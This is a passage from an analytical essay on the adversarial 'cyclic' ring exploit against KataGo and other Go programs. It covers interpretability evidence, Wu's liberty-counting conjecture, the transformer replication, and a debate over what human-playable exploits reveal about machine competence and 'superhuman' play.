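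Wang and colleagues then looked inside KataGo's network, which processes a position in about 40 steps, or layers. Each layer contains 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. When they broke the ring, two or three channels at layer 26 changed across the whole board, but earlier layers showed no comparable change. The same channels also differed between the original network and one that had trained on ring positions. Moving a stone in a position where the ring was already broken had no such effect.

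This is good evidence that those channels respond to rings, but weaker evidence that they cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved, and they examined only a few positions. By some measures, the original and repaired networks began to differ several layers earlier, so layer 26 may just be where an earlier error becomes easy to see.

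Wu has suggested that the error may lie in how the network counts liberties. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to pass information about liberties from one stone to the next. This information stops at the end of an ordinary chain, but in a ring it can travel all the way round, and the network may have no way to detect that it has already counted a stone. It might then count a ring's five liberties as ten after two laps and fifteen after three.

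Wu's idea explains why KataGo rates rings as safe with such high confidence, and it fits the way one stone can change that rating. But it is still a conjecture, because nobody has found this counting process in the network. The difference at layer 26 fits the idea, but it would also fit other explanations.

Wu also proposed that the problem might come from KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Most other strong Go programs use the same type of network. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program with a vision transformer, in which a single layer can combine information from any parts of the board. They estimated that it played at about the level of the best professionals at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits.

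The new program had the same weakness. The original attacker beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without extra training, and a retrained version won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. *Vision transformer* reports that Pelrine also beat it by hand at 65,536 visits. He concentrated on giving his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that the program would have to detect the danger early. Tseng and colleagues say this was the easiest of the attacks Pelrine copied in their study.

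The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is the most likely remaining cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would avoid the problem. Their program became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of becoming less so as it grew stronger. Its only loss to a professional came after it misplayed the flying dagger opening. It had trained without the positions that Wu added to KataGo's training, so self-play seems to have left the same gap in both programs.

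The transformer result doesn't rule out Wu's idea about counting. A transformer can pass information directly across the board, but it may still learn to add up a group's liberties step by step. To test that, someone would have to build rings with different numbers of liberties and check whether the network's internal count rises as it should if Wu is right.

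## What a human-playable exploit shows about a program's competence

If Wu is right, KataGo counts liberties in a way that works for nearly every group and fails for large rings. Some writers have drawn a broader conclusion, that Go programs never understood which groups are safe. The argument has three steps:

- A player who understands when a group is alive judges easy cases correctly, whatever the group's shape.
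- KataGo misjudges rings that an intermediate player reads correctly.
- KataGo therefore lacks this understanding, and has learned something else that usually gives the same answer.

Human-playable exploits make this argument more plausible. When an attack needs exact moves that only a machine can find, the fault may have no short description. Pelrine could copy the cyclic attack because one sentence is enough to describe what KataGo gets wrong.

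The ring became famous because it was easy to explain, but it may not be a typical weakness. In an August 2026 interview with Lantz in *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse said he thinks KataGo misjudges many patterns that are harder for people to grasp than the ring.

### Who makes the argument

After Pelrine's wins became public, Marcus, a scientist and critic of current AI, wrote in *David beats Go-liath* that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" or relied partly on huge amounts of data. He took the wins as a reminder that such systems may fail to apply what they know to new situations.

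The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Wang's co-authors, similarly told the US Senate that superhuman performance "may sometimes be illusory" because a program may fail in situations unlike its training data (Russell 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He also testified that an average player could beat the top programs this way. That goes beyond the evidence, since Pelrine is a strong amateur and the only reported success by a 5-kyu player was a single game.

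Wang and colleagues claim less in the full paper, where they describe "blind spots" and severe mistakes that a human would avoid, and conclude that greater strength doesn't guarantee robustness. They also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

The blog post *Go has been un-solved* matches the three steps most closely. Its author had been certain that Go programs would learn liberties and live groups properly, because the game has so few basic concepts, but concluded that KataGo had instead learned "something pretty similar that generalized well enough during training".

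### People misjudge easy cases too

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards, and they look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Strong players also make elementary mistakes. Kramnik blundered a piece against Deep Fritz in 2002, and nobody concluded that he didn't understand how pieces are lost. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" to mean scoring a machine against an inflated picture of what people can do.

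Go players learn that an eye is usually false, meaning that its owner will eventually have to fill it, if the opponent holds two of the four points diagonal to it. A two-headed dragon is a group that lives even though both of its eyes look false by this rule. In the simplest case, two chains of stones meet at both eyes and form a loop. Each chain has both eyes as liberties, so the opponent can't legally fill either one. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says this shape tricks people too at first.

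It is therefore too strict to expect someone who understands a concept to get every easy case right. But these human mistakes differ from KataGo's. Deep Fritz couldn't make Kramnik blunder a piece whenever it needed to, whereas Pelrine beat JBXKata005 with the same plan in 14 of 15 games. A person who has measured the lines can disregard how they look, and Wu says people usually pick up the idea behind the two-headed dragon quickly once someone explains it. It would be fairer to expect a player who understands when groups are alive not to keep misjudging the same kind of easy case, given time to check.

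### How well people read rings

Wang and colleagues thought that someone with a few months' experience might have saved KataGo's ring in the game they analysed. This is a plausible expert opinion, but they didn't test it by showing ring positions to players of different strengths.

The trained program's games on KGS are indirect evidence of whether people fall for the trap. It ranked at only about 17 kyu, so most of its opponents can't have. But the program was predicting KataGo's replies rather than theirs, and many of them may have won without having to judge whether a ring of stones was safe.

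The claim that KataGo misjudges rings also depends on the version. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. Morse said the attack no longer works for people who try it, because training has dealt with its most obvious forms. Neither provided game records, and in Tseng and colleagues' attacks the May 2024 network still misjudged some rings. The claim about rings is most reliable for networks from before December 2022, when Wu began adding ring positions to the training games.

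### A rare position or a missing concept

In a comment under the blog post, Wu offered an explanation based on how rarely rings occur. He estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason appear naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years, and Go news outlets usually report it.

Wu compared the network's likely method with a common programming mistake, which is to explore a set of connected points without keeping a list of those already visited. A routine without the list is simpler, needs less memory, and still works on any shape without loops. If the simpler method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of games, training does little to favour the more complicated one.

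Wu was more than 70% confident that the rarity of relevant training data and the convolutional design together explained the weakness. Tseng and colleagues' later transformer has the same weakness, which makes the convolutional design a less likely cause but doesn't count against the rarity of the data.

The rarity of these positions explains KataGo's mistake but doesn't refute the argument, because a network that counts by the simpler method has learned something that only usually agrees with the correct count. The fault is narrow, however. Wu pointed out that KataGo correctly judges similar positions in which the surrounding stones don't form a loop, whether most of their liberties lie outside or are shared with the group they surround. A program with no grasp of life and death could hardly do that.

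Understanding can also come in degrees. Suppose 1,000 groups from ordinary games include one large ring. An intermediate player who reads the ring correctly but misjudges 5% of the other groups makes about 50 mistakes, while KataGo might misjudge only the ring. KataGo is then much better at telling which groups are alive in ordinary games. But its one mistake is more worrying than any one of the player's, because an opponent can cause it on purpose.

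### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Performance can overstate or understate competence. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety.

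*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines, asking when a strange failure reflects a deep difference in ability and when it is only superficial. According to *Just aware enough* (2026), Firestone argues that a fair comparison must account for limits particular to the machine. Someone defending KataGo would therefore need to name a limit that kept it from using what it had learned.

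An exploit may work because the program searches too little. This explains many failures of the old chess programs, and more search helped KataGo too. But in five of the positions that Wang and colleagues tested, KataGo still failed with a billion visits, although a person could work out the answer by counting liberties. A search can also succeed just by reaching the capture, which doesn't show that the network can judge the ring of stones beforehand.

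A program may also make mistakes because it lacks direct access to information it needs. A language model, for example, may receive the word "strawberry" in three chunks, without direct access to its letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares the resulting mistakes to a limit of perception and warns against drawing strong conclusions from them about the model's reasoning. This explanation doesn't fit KataGo well, because its input includes every stone on the board. Slow passing of information across the board doesn't explain the mistakes either, since the transformer doesn't have that limit and still misjudges rings.

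Another way to look for hidden competence is to check a different output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that can't answer a psychological test in the required format but may still show the ability in the probabilities it gives to different answers. KataGo's network also predicts who will end up with each point of the board. If this output showed the ring as lost while the estimated chance of winning stayed above 99%, the network would have had the right information, but its estimate of the winner would not have reflected it. Wu reported that training on rings changed both the network's preferred moves and its estimates of who would win, which suggests that both had been wrong.

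*Just aware enough* also gives Harding and Sharadin's definition that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries" under suitable conditions. By this standard, the 2022 network could judge ordinary groups but not large rings. The evidence that it had a hidden ability to judge rings is weak, though nobody has ruled that out.

### A program that cannot learn between games

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005 partly because the program was frozen and could not learn from one game to the next. A person who lost a large ring of stones in the first game would probably watch for the same plan in the second. If that person then won the other 14 games, the score would be reversed, even though the first-game misjudgement was just as bad. The number of repeated wins therefore reflects the program's inability to learn as much as its understanding of Go.

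The objection doesn't explain the first loss. JBXKata005 had 28 turns to save its ring in one of Pelrine's games, and a person would notice the danger in that time without having lost an earlier game.

A comparison of how a person and a program learn should include the program's training. Libratus calculated its own fixes overnight, but KataGo's took much longer. Two months after KataGo's training runs began using ring positions as the starting point for a few tenths of a percent of games, its evaluation of those positions was still improving from one network to the next.

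For this particular concept, Wu contrasts networks with people, who often understand the key idea after a few examples and seem to apply it more widely. A network seems to need examples of many combinations of liberties, eyes and ko fights, and may still fail on one it hasn't seen.

People can learn and still have weaknesses that a program can exploit. Some grandmasters lose blitz games to a version of Leela adapted to human mistakes, even though they start with an extra knight and know what they are playing. To compare fairly how people and programs do when they first face an exploit, researchers would need to train an attacker on a model of human play and have it play many people once each. The program that beat KataGo can't provide this comparison because it learned to exploit KataGo's weaknesses rather than people's.

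### What people have learned from Go programs

Go programs have also found good ideas that people had missed. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero developed during 40 days of self-play. The program discovered the standard corner sequences that people play, then replaced some of them with new ones. Silver worked on the project and has an interest in its reputation, but he also reports that top players now study the new sequences and use them in competition.

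Wu had a similar experience when KataGo analysed Go on a 7-by-7 board, which people had been trying to solve since at least the 1990s. Its analysis matched many of their lines but also turned up a surprising move that seems to gain Black a point under Japanese rules. Morse uses KataGo to test his own ideas. He guesses that a different move would raise the predicted score by half a point, checks it, and if the score falls instead, tries to work out why.

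In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues looked for the influence of programs in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They added stones to a position at random and measured which groups and contested areas changed together in KataGo's predictions of who would own them. Since 2016, professionals have kept more of the board unsettled and interdependent, close to Leela Zero's level.

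This fits the idea that players learned from programs, but the rise began after 2008, before AlphaGo existed. Interdependence also doesn't measure skill, since random moves produced more of it for most of the game. Cerioli and colleagues also found that human errors became more frequent as fights accumulated. Players' adoption of particular sequences is better evidence that they had something to learn from the programs.

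These discoveries make it hard to argue, as Marcus does, that Go programs have only "massive data without true depth". AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and still found sequences that experts came to prefer. But the discoveries don't resolve Marcus's other worry, about unusual styles of play. Corner sequences come up in nearly every game of self-play and large rings hardly ever do, so a program can judge corner sequences very well but still misjudge large rings.

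### Three meanings of "superhuman"

"Superhuman" usually refers to average results, and the best Go programs clearly meet that standard. Morse estimates that the program FineArt wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals even when it gives them a two-stone handicap.

A program's average win rate depends on who its opponents are. Suppose KataGo beats top players 97% of the time when they don't use the cyclic attack, but only 7% of the time when they do. Its overall win rate would stay above 50% until about 52% of its opponents used the attack. It could remain superhuman on average while a large minority of players knew how to beat it almost every time.

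A stricter meaning of "superhuman" requires the program to beat people who have prepared for it. This is roughly the standard behind the blog post's later title, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. One critic replied that the real winner was the trained attacker, which had used a lot of computing to find the plan. The post's author pointed out that anyone due to play the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer and would still deserve credit for winning. Nobody can memorise millions of positions, so the computer has to supply an idea that the player can understand and apply.

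The critic thought the credit would be doubtful if the player could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times. This is a fair worry about the comparison, because Wang and colleagues had this kind of access to KataGo. The critic also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player could use, which seems the more important difference. Morse says that anyone who hunted for Shin's mistakes would find some, but exploiting them would probably take a player close to Shin's strength.

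This definition works only if it specifies how much preparation the human player is allowed. The Generals.io agent still meets it after 249 games against Mithraaaa, while the 2022 version of KataGo does not. It is unknown whether AlphaStar meets it, because no outside player could study the final version and then play it in a long match.

The third meaning of competence is worst-case performance, or how a program does against the best possible opponent. Wins and losses alone can't measure this. With a komi that rules out draws, one colour can always win with perfect play, so a perfect player with that colour would beat both KataGo and Shin every time. A useful measure also needs something like the margin of defeat or the effort needed to find a winning plan.

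Morse guesses that a perfect player who didn't know KataGo's weaknesses would gain at most about 14 points against it, and probably only about seven. The trained attacker usually won by more than 100 points. So a program could play almost perfectly against opponents who aren't looking for its weaknesses and still lose badly to one who exploits them. Morse bases the guess partly on how closely matched the top programs are, but programs that share a weakness could be evenly matched without being close to perfect.

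Which meaning of competence to use depends on the purpose. Average performance is enough for someone who wants a strong practice partner, but results against prepared opponents matter more in a match with a prize. Wang and colleagues stress the worst case because similar failures in financial trading or self-driving vehicles could do serious harm. Russell's word "illusory" is too strong for KataGo's play in ordinary games, but it fits the assumption that KataGo's strength carries over to every legal position.

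### Observations that would favour each reading

Some of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means, which no experiment can settle. The rest is about whether KataGo lacks a general way of judging groups or has one that fails in a few rare positions or under particular limits. Several tests could help tell which.

| Test | Would favour a missing concept | Would favour a local gap or performance limit |
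|---|---|---|
| Show the same rings to networks and intermediate players | Players do well, and networks do badly even with deep search | Players make similar mistakes, or modest extra search corrects the networks |
| Look for liberty counts inside the network | The count rises with each lap of the ring | The correct count is there, but later layers don't use it |
| Train on some kinds of ring and test on others | The improvement stays with the kinds used in training | The improvement carries over to new kinds |
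| Keep repairing the network and retraining attackers | Simple new attacks keep appearing | New attacks become rare or need a machine's precision |

The last two tests have given mixed results so far. KataGo now evaluates most known ring positions correctly, but retrained attackers kept beating repaired networks. Pelrine found one of the newer ring attacks much easier to copy than another. Work on the network's internal counts has made less progress. A researcher who had studied Leela Zero commented on the blog post that a group looking into a problem related to liberty counting hadn't got very far.
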